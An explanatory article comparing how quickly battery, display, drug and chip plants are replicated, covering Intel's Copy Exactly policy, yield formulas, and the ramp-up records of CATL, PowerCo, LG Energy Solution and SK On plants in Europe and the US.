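# Copying factories: batteries, displays and medicines compared with chip fabs

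## What does copying a factory involve, and how is its speed measured?

In manufacturing, replication means building another production line or plant from a design and process that already work elsewhere. Makers of battery cells, flat-panel displays, medicines and computer chips usually add capacity this way because developing a new process is slow and uncertain. The speed of replication also interests people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence. Some of them think an industrial explosion is possible, in which automated factories build more automated factories and physical output grows ever faster. How plausible that is depends partly on how long a copy takes today and which parts of the work take the most time.

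Estimates of how long a factory takes to build can differ by years, even for the same factory, because people measure to different endpoints. Some count until the building is finished, others until the machines are installed, and others until the factory is steadily making good product.

### From decision to full output

Suppose a company that already runs one battery-cell plant decides to build a second, with a nameplate capacity of 40 gigawatt-hours of cells a year. Nameplate capacity is the output a plant is designed for, which it may never reach. At that output, the second plant would supply about 670,000 cars a year with 60-kilowatt-hour batteries. The durations below are illustrative.

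| Stage | What the company has at the end of it | Months after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | Land, permission to build, agreed power and water connections | 0–12 |
| Building shell | A closed, weatherproof hall | 12–21 |
| Dry rooms and utilities | Controlled air, power, gases and water at the machines | 18–27 |
| Equipment installation | Machines in place and running: installed capacity | 24–33 |
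| Trial production | First cells, few of them fit for sale | 30–38 |
| Qualification | A customer's acceptance of cells from this line | 36–42 |
| Ramp | Sustained output near nameplate capacity | 42–72 |

The first stage, permitting, produces no visible progress on the site and can take longer than construction. Intel (1998), the American chip maker, reported in its technology journal that environmental permitting often needed more lead time than building and starting up a plant. The building's shell goes up quickly by comparison. Inside it, the company then has to build clean rooms, where filters keep particles off the product. Battery factories also need dry rooms, because moisture spoils the cells. According to Fraunhofer's *Mastering Ramp-up of Battery Production*, a guide by German production researchers, engineers design a dry room's air system for a maximum number of people in the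 room at once.

Fraunhofer estimates that a 13 gigawatt-hour plant occupies about 60,000 square metres and has more than 100 machines. Large battery plants consist of several uniform lines of seven to ten gigawatt-hours each, so much of the copying happens within a single plant. The imaginary plant would have four to six lines, and the first could be making cells for sale before the last was installed.

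Trial production starts with small batches, often on a pilot line elsewhere, and moves on to cells made on the production machines under production conditions. Qualification proves to a customer or regulator that the line makes the product to specification. The ramp, which can begin only after qualification, is the period from first saleable output to sustained output near nameplate capacity. Fraunhofer puts the typical delay in reaching the start of production at three to nine months. In its model of a 40-gigawatt-hour plant in Germany, each day of delay costs about 1.1 million euros in lost profit.

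The ramp is slow for practical reasons. Battery makers coat metal foil with a wet paste and dry it. They start the coating machine at low speed to save material while they learn the settings, then work up towards 60 to 80 metres a minute. Some coating faults show up only when the finished cell gets its first charge, and by then the line has made many more cells with the same fault.

So the company can truthfully announce that it built the plant in nine months, from month 12 to month 21. It is also true that the plant took five years from the start of construction to reach full output, in month 72. That was six years after the decision and two and a half years after the first saleable cell. Some real battery plants have needed more than five years to come near nominal output.

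What the plant sells in the meantime depends on two ratios. Yield is the share of units started that come out good; the rest is scrap. Utilisation is the share of nameplate capacity at which the company runs the plant. If nameplate capacity counts cells started, then

good output = nameplate capacity × utilisation × yield.

At 60% utilisation and 20% scrap, the 40-gigawatt-hour plant delivers 19.2 gigawatt-hours. Utilisation and yield need separate attention because they can fall for unrelated reasons. Low yield is a technical failure, but low utilisation can come from broken machines, missing staff or a lack of orders, and a plant without orders may still be an excellent copy. Fraunhofer reports that scrap of 15 to 30% is common in the first years of battery production and is still about 10% after five years. At the modelled plant, each percentage point of scrap costs about 30,000 euros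 a day.

### Why small losses ruin long processes

Losses multiply along a production line. Minitab's *What are throughput yield (YTP) and rolled throughput yield (YRT)?*, a help page from a maker of statistics software, has the example of a firm that prints, laminates and cuts labels. Of 1,000 labels, 950 survive printing, 800 of those survive laminating, and 700 of those survive cutting. The step yields are 95%, 84% and 88%, and multiplying them gives the final yield of 70%. In general, for a process of n steps,

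final yield = y₁ × y₂ × … × yₙ.

If each of n steps has the same yield y, the final yield is yⁿ, so a final yield of 90% requires y = 0.9^(1/n). That is about 99.5% per step for 20 steps and about 99.99%, or one loss in 10,000, for 1,000 steps. A plant with a 99.5% yield at each of 1,000 steps would scrap more than 99% of what it started. Fraunhofer counts up to 140 steps in making a car battery cell, which would require about 99.92% per step for the same final yield.

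Intel's figures for chip making give an idea of how much an industry's yield can rise. In 1975, 40% of wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made in batches) got through the line, 40% of the chips on them worked, and 90% of those passed assembly and final test, for an overall yield of 14%. By 1997 the three figures were 90%, 85% and 99%, or 76% overall. Repairs complicate the count because a repaired unit leaves as good product but has used machine time twice. Lecture notes from Florida International University (2012) use the term "hidden factory" for such rework.

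Dirt is a large source of loss wherever a product has a sensitive surface. The simplest formula for it is

yield = exp(−A × D),

where A is the area of the product and D the average number of damaging defects per unit of area. To see where it comes from, divide the product into a very large number n of tiny patches. Each patch has a chance AD/n of catching a defect, and the product works only if every patch escapes, which has probability (1 − AD/n)ⁿ. As the patches shrink, this tends to exp(−AD). It is the multiplication rule again, with patches of surface in place of steps.

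The same amount of dirt spoils a greater share of large products than small ones, because a larger product is more likely to have a defect and a single one can ruin it. In a lecture in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Control of Manufacturing Processes* (2008), the engineer Duane Boning gives the example of a wafer with eight damaging defects. If the factory cuts it into 100 chips, at least 92 of them are good. If each wafer is instead a single chip, and wafers have eight such defects on average, only about one wafer in 3,000 is expected to be good.

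Real factories do somewhat better than this. IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* calls the simple formula overly pessimistic because defects tend to cluster, and several defects on one chip ruin only that chip. Chip engineers often use (1 + AD/c)^(−c) instead, where a lower c means stronger clustering. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips, uses this formula, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Yield Modeling* (2008) puts c at 1.5 to 2 for typical memory chips and processors. With c = 2, the one-chip wafer would work 4% of the time, which is better than one in 3,000 but still far too low to be practical.

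The area A is set by the product design, so it is the same at every site. The defect density D is harder to copy because it depends on the particular building, its machines and the people who clean and maintain them. A line built from the right drawings can still have too high a D, and engineers bring it down by finding and removing one source of dirt after another.

### Three ways of copying

In exact copying, a company builds the new site to match the old one in every detail that could affect the product, so engineers have few differences to check when something goes wrong. The drawback is that the company buys the same machines even when better ones are available and copies the old line's weaknesses.

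A company can also keep a standard design for the layout, line size and list of machines, and improve it at each new plant using lessons from the last. Plants built this way should get cheaper and better over time, but each contains something untried, and a fix found at one may not work at another.

Drug makers commonly use technology transfer, the documented move of a process and the knowledge that goes with it from one site to another. The receiving site may have different machines and a different building, but it must then show, with trial batches and measurements, that its product matches the original. Allowing these differences gives a company much more freedom over where it produces, but the proof takes months.

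### Copy Exactly

Intel's Copy Exactly policy is the best-documented case of exact copying, and Intel adopted it after trying something closer to the equivalence method. In the mid-1980s the company was losing money to Japanese rivals that were better at manufacturing. Craig Barrett, who ran Intel's manufacturing and later became its chairman, recalled in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009) that half a dozen plants nominally used the same technology but had different equipment and recipes. Moving a product between them was almost impossible. Yield also fell whenever Intel transferred a new process into a factory, so regularly that the company called the drop the "Intel U", after the shape of the curve.

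Chris McDonald, the engineer who wrote Intel's account of the policy, traced the trouble to letting factories change machines and recipes during a transfer as long as the final product met its targets. With the 1.0-micron process (the figure gives the scale of the chip's features, and a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), two existing factories adapted the process to their own habits and needed several months of task-force work to catch up with the first factory. With the next process, at 0.8 microns, a reliability fault delayed a new factory by three months, and yields took about a year to match. That year was a large part of a process generation's life, which was only two to two and a half years according to *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces*, a master's thesis written at Intel (Fong, 1998).

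Intel's rule was to copy everything that might affect the process, or how staff run it, unless copying was physically impossible or a change brought an overwhelming competitive benefit. The rule allowed for European mains voltage but not for a vacuum line with fewer bends, even if the pressure was the same, because nobody could guarantee that it would stay the same under all conditions. China Daily (2006) reported that engineers matched the colour of workers' gloves and the type of fluorescent light, and that employees spent more than a year at a development laboratory in Oregon before taking their part of the recipe home. The long stay makes sense as a way to transfer tacit knowledge, the know-how that experienced staff have but process documents lack.

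The new line had to match the development line at four levels, and engineers applied statistical tests at each:

- the physical inputs, such as gas flows, temperatures and pressures, together with the pipe diameters and software behind them;
- the result of each process step, such as the thickness of a film;
- test structures that combine several steps;
- the finished product.

If a level failed to match, the engineers had to find the cause. They were not allowed to force a match by adjusting some other setting, because that could create a mismatch in another quantity, possibly one that nobody measured.

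Plant managers could no longer change the process on their own. When Barrett presented the plan at a meeting of 21 senior manufacturing executives, one asked whether they would vote on it, and he agreed but said that he had 22 votes. Under the procedure Fong described, a team with engineers from every site had to sponsor a change, a second team usually checked its effect on yield and reliability, and a Process Change Control Board gave final approval. All sites then made the change together, normally within a week.

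Fong took one small proposal through this system. He wanted furnaces to hold the next batch of wafers in a rack while they processed the current one. Factories had used the rack for two process generations, but a board member found that nobody had shown that wafers stayed clean in it, so Fong had to run an experiment. Another engineer worried that heat from the furnace might grow oxide on the waiting wafers, so Fong had to run a second. Neither experiment found a problem, and the change went through. Fong later thought that a search of the archive might have found an earlier particle test and saved a week.

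McDonald reported that two new factories matched the development line's yield on the 0.5-micron process, and that by the 0.25-micron generation new lines matched it from the first test wafer. When a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring, engineers had so few differences to examine that they found the cause, a typing error in a recipe, within a week. Many customers also stopped asking for lengthy requalification. These are Intel's claims about its own method, supported by yield curves without absolute figures. Intel had also trained its whole workforce in statistical process control in the late 1980s, and Barrett credits that training with a dramatic improvement by 1990, before the 0.5-micron transfers, so some of the gain probably came from the training. The typing error is better evidence for copying itself, because engineers found it quickly as a direct result of the lines being so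 alike.

McDonald advised against using the method while a process is still in development, when engineers need freedom to experiment, and against spending money to match things that don't affect the process. The method also requires a production line that already works. It saves time in trial production, qualification and ramp, but it doesn't shorten the wait for permits.

### From one plant to an industry

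The usual measure of growth across many plants is the doubling time, the time in which capacity or output doubles at a given growth rate. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles after T years when (1 + g)ᵀ = 2, and so

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

At 40% a year, T = 0.693 / 0.336, or just over two years.

The formula works for floor space, nameplate capacity or good output, but the results can differ widely. If an industry's nameplate capacity grows by 40% in a year while utilisation falls from 80% to 65% and yield stays the same, good output rises by only 14%. At that rate, good output would take more than five years to double. In an industry whose young plants are still ramping up, good output can instead grow faster than capacity.

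The time needed to copy one plant also doesn't determine how fast the industry doubles. An industry whose plants each take six years to fill can still double every two years if companies start enough plants at once and can find the machines, trained people and customers for all of them.

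## How does CATL repeat its battery plants across sites?

CATL (Contemporary Amperex Technology), a Chinese company, is the world's largest maker of lithium-ion batteries. It reported having 13 manufacturing bases at the end of 2024, with 11 in China and one each in Germany and Hungary. It also reported a combined capacity of 676 gigawatt-hours that year and production of 516 gigawatt-hours, a utilisation of 76%. Few companies have had as much practice at copying factories, so its record gives some idea of which delays practice can remove.

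### From powder to finished cell

A battery cell has two electrodes, which are metal foils coated with a material that takes up and releases lithium. A porous plastic film called the separator keeps them apart. A liquid called the electrolyte soaks the assembly and lets lithium ions move between the electrodes. CATL makes its cells roughly as follows.

1. Mixing: machines blend powders with a binder and a solvent into a paste called slurry. The positive electrode is usually a compound of lithium with nickel, cobalt and manganese (NCM) or with iron and phosphate (LFP). The negative electrode is mostly graphite.
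2. Coating and drying: a coating machine spreads one slurry on aluminium foil and the other on copper foil, and long ovens evaporate the solvent.
3. Pressing: heavy rollers squeeze the coating to a set thickness, which also determines how easily the electrolyte can get into its pores.
4. Slitting: cutters divide the wide foil into strips and shape the metal tabs that will carry the current.
5. Winding: a machine rolls the strips up with the separator between them. Some other makers cut sheets and stack them instead.
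6. Filling: machines put the roll in a metal can, weld on the lid, bake the cell under vacuum to drive out moisture and inject the electrolyte.
7. First charge: a slow charge builds a thin film on the graphite that protects the electrolyte from breaking down further. It also releases gas, which has to come out before the final seal.
8. Ageing: the cells stand, often for a week or more, and machines measure their voltage. A cell that loses voltage too fast probably has a tiny internal short circuit.

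Winding and welding are among the easier steps to reproduce because they are mechanical, and an X-ray or a leak test can show almost at once whether they went wrong. Mixing, coating and drying are harder because the right settings depend on things that differ between sites. A new batch of powder can change how the slurry flows. An oven that dries the coating too fast draws the binder towards the surface, and the coating may later peel off the foil. Engineers can copy the temperature setting from the old plant, but the coating will dry differently if the new oven moves air in another way.

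These faults are expensive because they are discovered late. A line making ten gigawatt-hours a year of half-kilowatt-hour cells would produce about 55,000 cells a day. If a fault appeared only after two weeks of ageing, about 770,000 cells might have it by then.

### What CATL keeps the same, and what it changes

CATL calls its production system "extreme manufacturing". The system includes more than 7,000 quality control points and a line design called PSL, which the company says it has installed across its plants. Cameras inspect the product, and engineers simulate the production process on computers. One quality management system covers every site, and cells from a new plant must pass the tests CATL requires worldwide.

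For plants outside China, CATL says it has developed small, standardised, modular buildings to make construction faster and less costly. It fills them with lines that staff can switch between products, and it refines the design after each plant. This makes its method closer to an evolving standard design than to Intel's Copy Exactly. CATL has said much less than Intel did about how closely one line matches another, so outsiders can't tell how much of a new plant copies earlier ones.

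The company also says that its system has reduced the failure rate of its cells from parts per million to parts per billion. The claim is imprecise, because "parts per billion" could mean one failure per billion cells or several hundred. At half a kilowatt-hour per cell, CATL made about a billion cells in 2024, so a rate of one per billion would mean a single failure in that year's production. A low failure rate also does not imply a high yield, because a plant could scrap a tenth of its cells and still ship almost no bad ones if its tests caught them. CATL says that PSL also raises yield, speed and output per worker, but it gives no figures that would allow a comparison between sites.

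CATL varies its products and plant sizes from site to site. *CATL erobert Europa*, in the Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin, described each European plant as tailored to nearby carmakers: Volkswagen for the German plant, BMW and Mercedes-Benz for the Hungarian one, and Stellantis for the Spanish one. The Hungarian plant makes both NCM and LFP cells, while the Spanish one will make only LFP.

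The production lines also seem to differ. CATL planned six lines for 14 gigawatt-hours in Germany, or a little over two per line, and has four lines for about 40 gigawatt-hours in Hungary, or about ten per line. CATL may count lines differently at the two sites, but a fourfold difference suggests that the Hungarian plant is not a simple copy of the German one.

### Arnstadt: quick first cells, slow ramp

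CATL's first plant outside China is in Arnstadt, in the German state of Thuringia. The company says construction began in 2018. According to Just Auto's *CATL begins battery cell production in Germany*, the plant started by making modules, groups of cells joined in a frame, in 2021 and received a permit to make cells in April 2022. The permit covered an initial eight gigawatt-hours a year, and further production lines were to raise this to 14.

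CATL's German plant produced its first cells in December 2022, eight months after the permit. In the company's announcement, Matthias Zentgraf, its president for Europe, called reaching full capacity the top priority for the coming year (AAP, *CATL's German plant kicks off cell production*).

At that point the plant depended heavily on visiting staff. Eurofound's *CATL, Business expansion in Germany* (2023), an EU agency's database entry, records that 400 skilled workers flew in from China to help 600 German colleagues start a 500-metre line. CATL planned five more lines and wanted to hire 1,800 to 2,000 new employees by the end of 2023.

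Full capacity took much longer than a year. In October 2025, almost three years after the first cells, Germany's trade and investment agency, GTAI, still described CATL as gradually ramping up production at Arnstadt (*Battery Producer to Expand Eastern German Test Capacity*, 2025). Three months later, Cui's *Germany weighs boon and bane of China's industrial expansion* (2026) reported from inside the plant that it produced 14 gigawatt-hours a year. That equals the planned capacity, so the figure may describe the plant's capacity rather than its actual output. Cui also reported more than 1,700 employees, fewer than CATL had wanted by the end of 2023. A smaller workforce would fit a plant still running below capacity, but it could also reflect good automation.

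The reason for the slow ramp-up at Arnstadt is also unclear. CATL has acknowledged that growth in Europe's electric-car market slowed in these years, so a lack of orders may have held back output. Without separate figures for scrap and utilisation, Arnstadt is weak evidence of how well CATL's process transfers to new sites. It does show that a company with 11 bases at home could take three years or more to reach full output at a fairly small plant abroad.

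### Debrecen: equipped, then waiting

CATL announced its second European plant, in Debrecen in eastern Hungary, in August 2022. It planned to invest 7.34 billion euros and eventually reach a capacity of 100 gigawatt-hours a year. Work on the first cell building began in summer 2023, according to *CATL startet Probebetrieb im neuen Akkuwerk in Debrecen* (2026), from the German electric-car site ecomento. CATL said in Debrecen Sun's *Battery module assembly has started at CATL's new module factory building* (2026) that by May 2026 the building was complete and the machines were in place, but the company still lacked permits to make cells.

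The authorities granted CATL's Debrecen plant its use permit in August, after the company corrected faults they had found. Trial production began on 22 September 2026 on two of the four lines. The other two were to follow after technical adjustments, according to Világgazdaság's *Nézze meg a CATL Debrecen termelésbe álló gyáráról készült első képeket* (2026), which the Hungarian business daily published after touring the plant.

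More than four months passed between the announcement that the plant was equipped and the first trial cells. Fraunhofer estimates the lost profit for a German plant of the same size at 1.1 million euros a day, which would come to about 145 million euros over that wait. Permits don't explain all of the wait, since engineers need some time to test new machines anyway. Nor do they explain the plant's whole delay, because *CATL erobert Europa* had given autumn 2025 as the planned start of production, and the machines were not all in place by then. By June 2026 Mercedes-Benz was getting the batteries for a new electric van from China because Debrecen was behind schedule, according to *CATL liefert aus China statt aus Debrecen* (2026), a German financial news item.

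Local demands also changed the plant. Residents and civil groups sued over its environmental permit in March 2023, and a court dismissed the case on 29 October 2026. In the meantime, the authorities had amended the permit four times. The judge said the fourth amendment, in 2025, had fundamentally changed the plant's technical parameters, according to Világgazdaság's *Drámai fordulat a debreceni CATL-gyár ügyében* (2026). The amendment fixed the descriptions of the production processes, cut water use sharply and changed the rules for waste water and emissions. So however standard CATL's drawings were, the Hungarian authorities were still settling parts of the design two years after construction had begun.

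Debrecen also shows that a plant's reported status can be misleading. CATL counted it among its 13 bases at the end of 2024, 21 months before the site produced a cell. The company had been assembling modules in a rented hall there since that autumn. In October 2026, ecomento's *CATL plant mit weiteren Batterie-Gigafabriken in Europa* (2026) listed Debrecen as a 100-gigawatt-hour plant that was ramping up production, but CATL had installed only about 40 gigawatt-hours of capacity, and half the lines had only just begun trial production.

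The remaining 60 gigawatt-hours of capacity may never be built. Hungary's new government opposes the expansion and has stopped the handover of railway land that CATL needs for the next phase, according to Világgazdaság's *Ünnepel Vitézy Dávid államtitkára* (2026).

CATL probably builds faster in China than abroad, though public dates allow only a rough comparison. Just Auto reported that the company broke ground at Jining, in the eastern Chinese province of Shandong, in late 2022, a few months after it announced Debrecen. By the end of 2024, CATL listed Jining as a manufacturing base for car and storage batteries. That doesn't prove Jining was making cells, because Debrecen was on the same list. CATL itself gives slow construction as a reason for designing special buildings for use abroad, which is better evidence that it builds faster in China.

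### Zaragoza and the people who carry the process

CATL and the carmaker Stellantis are building CATL's third European plant at Figueruelas, near Zaragoza in Spain, as an equal joint venture. It will cost 4.1 billion euros and have a capacity of 50 gigawatt-hours. *CATL erobert Europa* earlier gave the end of 2026 as the start of production. MotorBox's *CATL vuole altre fabbriche di batterie in Europa*, based on an interview with CATL's Europe head, Matt Shen, later put completion of the site at March 2028.

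CATL is sending its own staff to set up its plant in Spain. Industriemagazin's *CATL baut dritte europäische Gigafactory in Spanien* put their number at about 2,000 and said they would also train Spanish workers. Industriemagazin's *1.700 Chinesen bauen Europas nächste Batteriefabrik auf* reported that up to 1,700 were expected at any one time. The two figures could both be right if the staff come in turns. Intel instead brought employees from its new factories to its laboratory.

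Shen said in an interview that people were CATL's greatest difficulty in Europe. He said the region had enough workers and specialists in single subjects, but lacked people who could combine chemistry, electrical and mechanical engineering, and reliability, and that training them took two to three years on average. He denied that European wages were a factor in bringing in Chinese staff.

Shen had an interest in saying so, because the plan for Spain had caused controversy. Staffing at Arnstadt partly supports him. The share of staff from China there fell from about 40% at the start to about 10%, as one would expect if they came mainly to pass on skills. In Debrecen, about half of the 3,000 employees are local, and CATL wants to raise that share to more than 90% by 2028, according to Világgazdaság's *Négy évvel a 3000 milliárdos bejelentés után már látható* (2026).

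Local workers may have taken over some jobs sooner than others. The Fujian provincial government (2025), in CATL's home province, said that local employees at Arnstadt now did most of the module integration, assembly and packaging, which come after the cell is finished. It is unclear from this statement who sets the coating machines, and a tenth of the workforce would be enough to fill the most demanding jobs.

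This dependence on experienced people limits how many plants a company can start at once. If each new plant needed 2,000 experienced staff for two years, a company that started one plant a year would always have 4,000 working away from its existing plants. CATL can probably spare that many, but a company with only one working plant could not. It would have to start plants more slowly until its newly trained staff were good enough to start the next one themselves.

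### PowerCo: a standard before an original

Volkswagen's battery subsidiary, PowerCo, had no full-scale plant when it began. Volkswagen laid the foundation stone of PowerCo's first factory in Salzgitter, northern Germany, in July 2022. It planned to produce 40 gigawatt-hours a year there, starting in 2025. The plant would also be the model for a "standard factory", with the same buildings, machines, processes and software at every site. The factories would make a "unified cell", a single format that could hold different chemistries and fit up to 80% of the group's electric models.

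PowerCo had some experience to draw on. Volkswagen already ran a pilot line at Salzgitter and had Gotion, a Chinese cell maker in which it is a large shareholder, as a technical partner. But a pilot line makes too few cells to show whether a process will work reliably at full speed for months. Volkswagen still laid the foundation stone of a second standard factory, near Valencia, in March 2023, more than two and a half years before Salzgitter made its first production cells.

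Those came in December 2025, just within the original schedule. By then Volkswagen had cut the first stage to 20 gigawatt-hours, half the planned size, because sales of electric cars were growing more slowly than it had expected. The cut is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the design.

Salzgitter produced its first cells about three years and five months after the foundation stone was laid. Debrecen took just over three years from the start of construction to trial cells, and Arnstadt took four or more. On this measure, the newcomer at Salzgitter did about as well as CATL, the market leader. This suggests that the time to a first cell depends mostly on construction, machine deliveries and permits, which a new company can buy or wait for. Experience should matter more during the ramp, when engineers have to raise speed and cut scrap, but first-cell dates don't measure that stage.

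A standard can still help a company that has no working plant to copy. Engineers draw the building once, the company can order machines in larger batches, and software written for one plant will run at the next. Most of those savings come before production ramps up. The standard can't include good coating or drying settings until somebody has found them in production, and a company that builds several plants before then may build the same mistake into all of them.

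CATL's older plants gave it practical help that PowerCo could not get from drawings. They supplied hundreds of experienced people for Arnstadt and a tested product to compare the new cells with. When Debrecen ran late, they also supplied the batteries for Mercedes-Benz.

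## Why did Korean battery makers lose yield abroad?

LG Energy Solution, South Korea's largest battery maker, completed a plant near Wrocław, Poland, in 2018, about four years before CATL made its first cells in Germany. It was then a division of the chemical company LG Chem, which had about twenty years of experience with batteries, but the plant was scrapping more than a fifth of its cells in late 2019. SK On, another large Korean maker, later had similar trouble in the United States and Hungary.

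CATL's slow ramp at Arnstadt could have come from poor yield or from a lack of orders. Managers and insiders have disclosed yields for some of the Korean makers' plants, so the two causes are easier to tell apart there.

### Two years to reach 90% at Wrocław

In July 2019 an LG executive said the Polish yield had not stabilised in the second quarter as the company had expected. He predicted it would reach 90% by the fourth quarter, according to *Sluggish yield from Poland adds to woes* in The Elec, a Korean technology news service. LG's battery business had lost 276 billion won (about 230 million dollars) in the first half of the year, only partly because of Poland. Argus' *LG Chem accelerates investment in EV batteries* (2019) attributed the second-quarter loss to the cost of expansion and to fires in LG's storage batteries.

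In October 2019 the yield at LG Chem's plant in Poland was only in the 70% range, people with direct knowledge of the plant told The Elec a year later. In February 2020 LG told investors that the yield was improving and should be normal in the second half of the year. It also warned that overall yield would fall in the first quarter because it was starting so many new lines at about the same time, Hwang reported in *LG Chem "Improving Yield at Poland Plant"*.

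New lines can lower a plant's average yield even while every line is improving. If three established lines run at 90% and two new ones of the same size start at 50%, the average is 74%.

In 2020 LG installed more automatic equipment to replace operators, whom it had struggled to find and train. It also hired Porsche Consulting, the carmaker's advisory firm, to improve the maintenance of its machines. The plant's president said in the consultants' own magazine that this could raise output by 14% without additional resources (*Porsche's Charging Up the Car Industry*). In August LG sent a task force to reorganise the plant over four months. According to The Elec, the team was to secure a stable yield and clear surplus stock. Workers also removed old equipment and waste slurry.

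By that autumn the plant's yield was close to 90%, and the fourth line at its second factory, which made cells for Volkswagen, was above 90%. LG credited the task force for the speed of the recovery. But the yield on the Volkswagen line was already rising when the task force arrived, so automation and another year of practice probably caused much of the improvement.

### What a 70% yield costs

In 2020 the Wrocław plant had seven lines and a planned capacity of 40 gigawatt-hours. Suppose a plant of that size runs at 60% of capacity with a yield of 70%. It starts 24 gigawatt-hours of cells a year and gets

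40 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 16.8 gigawatt-hours of good ones.

The other 7.2 gigawatt-hours are scrap. The plant uses materials for 1/0.7 = 1.43 cells for each cell it can sell, so the material cost per good cell is about 43% higher than with no scrap. Since no plant has a perfect yield, a fairer comparison is with a plant at 90% yield, which uses materials for 1.11 cells per good cell. The material cost is about 29% higher than at that plant.

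This calculation overstates the loss because it treats every rejected cell as complete and worthless, whereas the plant rejects some material before adding the more expensive parts and can sell scrap to recyclers. The loss is still serious because materials make up so much of the cost. The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* attributes 40 to 50% of the cost of producing an NCM cell to the active material in the positive electrode alone. On Fraunhofer's estimate of the cost of scrap, raising the yield from 70% to 90% would save a 40-gigawatt-hour plant running at full capacity about 600,000 euros a day.

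Suppose a second plant of the same size has a yield of 90% but orders for less than half its capacity. At 46.7% utilisation, it also delivers 16.8 gigawatt-hours but scraps only 1.9. Its engineers can do little about the shortfall because the plant already works. Output alone doesn't show which of the two plants has the technical problem.

### SK On and Ultium

SK On, the battery affiliate of the oil refiner SK Innovation, started two plants in Commerce, Georgia, in 2022 and was bringing a new plant in Hungary into production at about the same time. The Georgia plants had capacities of 10 and 12 gigawatt-hours a year, according to SMM's *SK On Consolidates Georgia Operations into Single Production System* (2026). In November 2022 SK Innovation told investors that yield and operating rates were stabilising at the first Georgia plant and the second Hungarian one (Choi, *SK Innovation "SK On,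 Stable Yield and Operation Rate"*, 2022).

The company did not give a percentage. The following May it said that better yield had added 57.7 billion won to its parent's operating profit in the first quarter. KED Global reported that yields in Georgia and Hungary had been relatively low and that, according to industry officials, SK On had never discussed its yield in public before (*SK Innovation's battery sales at record high, production yield improved*, 2023). SK On's battery business still lost 344.7 billion won that quarter, partly because of staff bonuses and a halt on one Georgia line after a Ford pickup caught fire during quality checks.

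SK On had to train a large workforce quickly in Georgia. The Georgia governor's office announced that the company had hired more than 2,600 people by the end of 2022, two years ahead of schedule. Most of the workers on the lines had therefore probably been making batteries for a year or less.

SK On reported a much better start at its third Hungarian plant, in Iváncsa. Commercial production began in the second quarter of 2024, and the company said yield passed 90% within three months, instead of the usual six. It credited newer equipment, more automation and experience from its earlier plants at Komárom, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A New 'SK Road' in Hungary... SK On Battery Plant Sailing Smoothly*.

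LG also did better at its next plants. Ultium Cells, its joint venture with General Motors (GM), started a plant in Ohio in late 2022. LG said the yield there was high from the start but again gave no number (The Asia Business Daily's *Ultium Cells' 2nd US Plant Also Fully Operational*). GM reported that the plant ran at 75% of full output in the third quarter of 2023 and reached 100% that November, about a year after it opened (MarkLines' *GM's Ultium Cells Ohio battery plant now running at full capacity*).

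GM nevertheless had too few batteries for its cars in 2023. The trouble was in assembling finished cells into modules, which required machines to put 24 cells in a box, weld their tabs and glue the parts together. GM started each assembly line at five modules an hour and planned to reach 30 in early 2023, but months of work on the drawings, alignment and flow of glue were not enough. In *How GM's Ultium Electric Car Revolution Went Off The Rails* (Voelcker, 2024), a GM vice-president says nobody had assembled modules this way before. So GM was struggling with a new process, while LG was making cells with almost no trouble using a process it knew.

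Ultium's second plant, at Spring Hill in Tennessee, opened in March 2024. Its head said the yield had passed 90% after one month, according to KED Global's *Ultium Cells Spring Hill* (2024). New employees practised on 16 simulators of production-line work. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told shareholders that Spring Hill was ramping up even faster than the Ohio plant because it applied lessons from Ohio (The Vindicator's *Ultium Cells powers GM profitability, CEO says* (2024)).

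These claims need some caution because the companies chose which figures to publish, and a month-old plant may be running only a few lines, perhaps slowly. A 90% yield there is a smaller achievement than 90% across Wrocław's seven lines. The much higher scrap rates that Fraunhofer reports for young plants suggest that SK On's "usual" six months is optimistic for the industry as a whole. Still, LG and SK On both reported faster starts after going through a difficult one abroad.

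Experience seems to have saved less time in construction. Spring Hill made its first deliveries about two and a half years after construction began, and Iváncsa reached commercial production in nearly three years. PowerCo, a newcomer, took almost three and a half years to produce its first cells at Salzgitter.

### Were the workers to blame?

In 2023 LG was still struggling to raise speed and quality at Wrocław. Youngjoon Shin, its chief technology officer, partly blamed the local workforce. He told a conference in Seoul that Polish workers felt less "ownership" than Korean ones and were "not good at handling something that we didn't give instructions for", according to Bloomberg's *European Workers Not as Diligent as Koreans, LG Energy Says* (2023). The head of Ecopro, a Korean maker of battery materials, agreed that workers at overseas plants were less hard-working. Shin also admitted LG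 had not understood Polish culture at first, and said programs rather than people should run factories.

His complaint about instructions is more informative than the one about attitude. If Korean operators could handle a problem that the instructions did not cover, they knew something that LG had not written down. New operators in Poland would lack that tacit knowledge however hard they worked. They had a lot to learn, because LG's pouch cells go through 15 production stages with more than 1,500 defined settings, according to Porsche.

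Laziness also doesn't explain the change in yield well. Yield rose from between 70% and 80% to nearly 90% in a year, and the Volkswagen line did better than the plant as a whole even though its workers came from the same region. The recovery doesn't rule out inexperience as a cause, however, because LG achieved it partly by automating work that operators had done. LG's trouble "securing" operators may have included people leaving as well as slow hiring. High turnover would have made inexperience worse, because each replacement has to learn the job.

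Language probably slowed this learning. Porsche's consultants and Fraunhofer both list language and cultural differences among the difficulties of increasing production at a new factory. An operator who notices that a coating looks wrong may need an interpreter to describe it to the engineer who knows what to do.

New products and machines might also have hurt the yield, though a new cell design does not seem to have been the main problem. LG was introducing a new long cell for Volkswagen, and the line for that cell had one of the best yields. It probably benefited from automation and from what engineers had learned on the earlier lines. InsideEVs also reported in 2020 that Wrocław would be LG's first plant dedicated to electric-car cells to use large-capacity mixers. Under a policy like Copy Exactly, engineers would normally have got the existing lines working before making either change.

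The speed of expansion explains more of the lost yield. LG predicted that starting many lines together would lower its yield, and that the effect would be worst where experienced people were scarce. Each new line needs engineers who can recognise a fault and find its cause, and a company that starts several at once has to divide the same few engineers among them. Inexperienced operators and language barriers then do more damage because less help is available.

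LG seems to have treated experience the same way. In July 2022, a few months before the Ohio plant started production, it put the head of its Polish operation in charge of North American production. It also gave him a team to help stabilise yield, quality and operating rates early, as Jeong reported in *LG Energy Solution Accelerates Establishment of 'Smart Factory' at Global Production Plants*.

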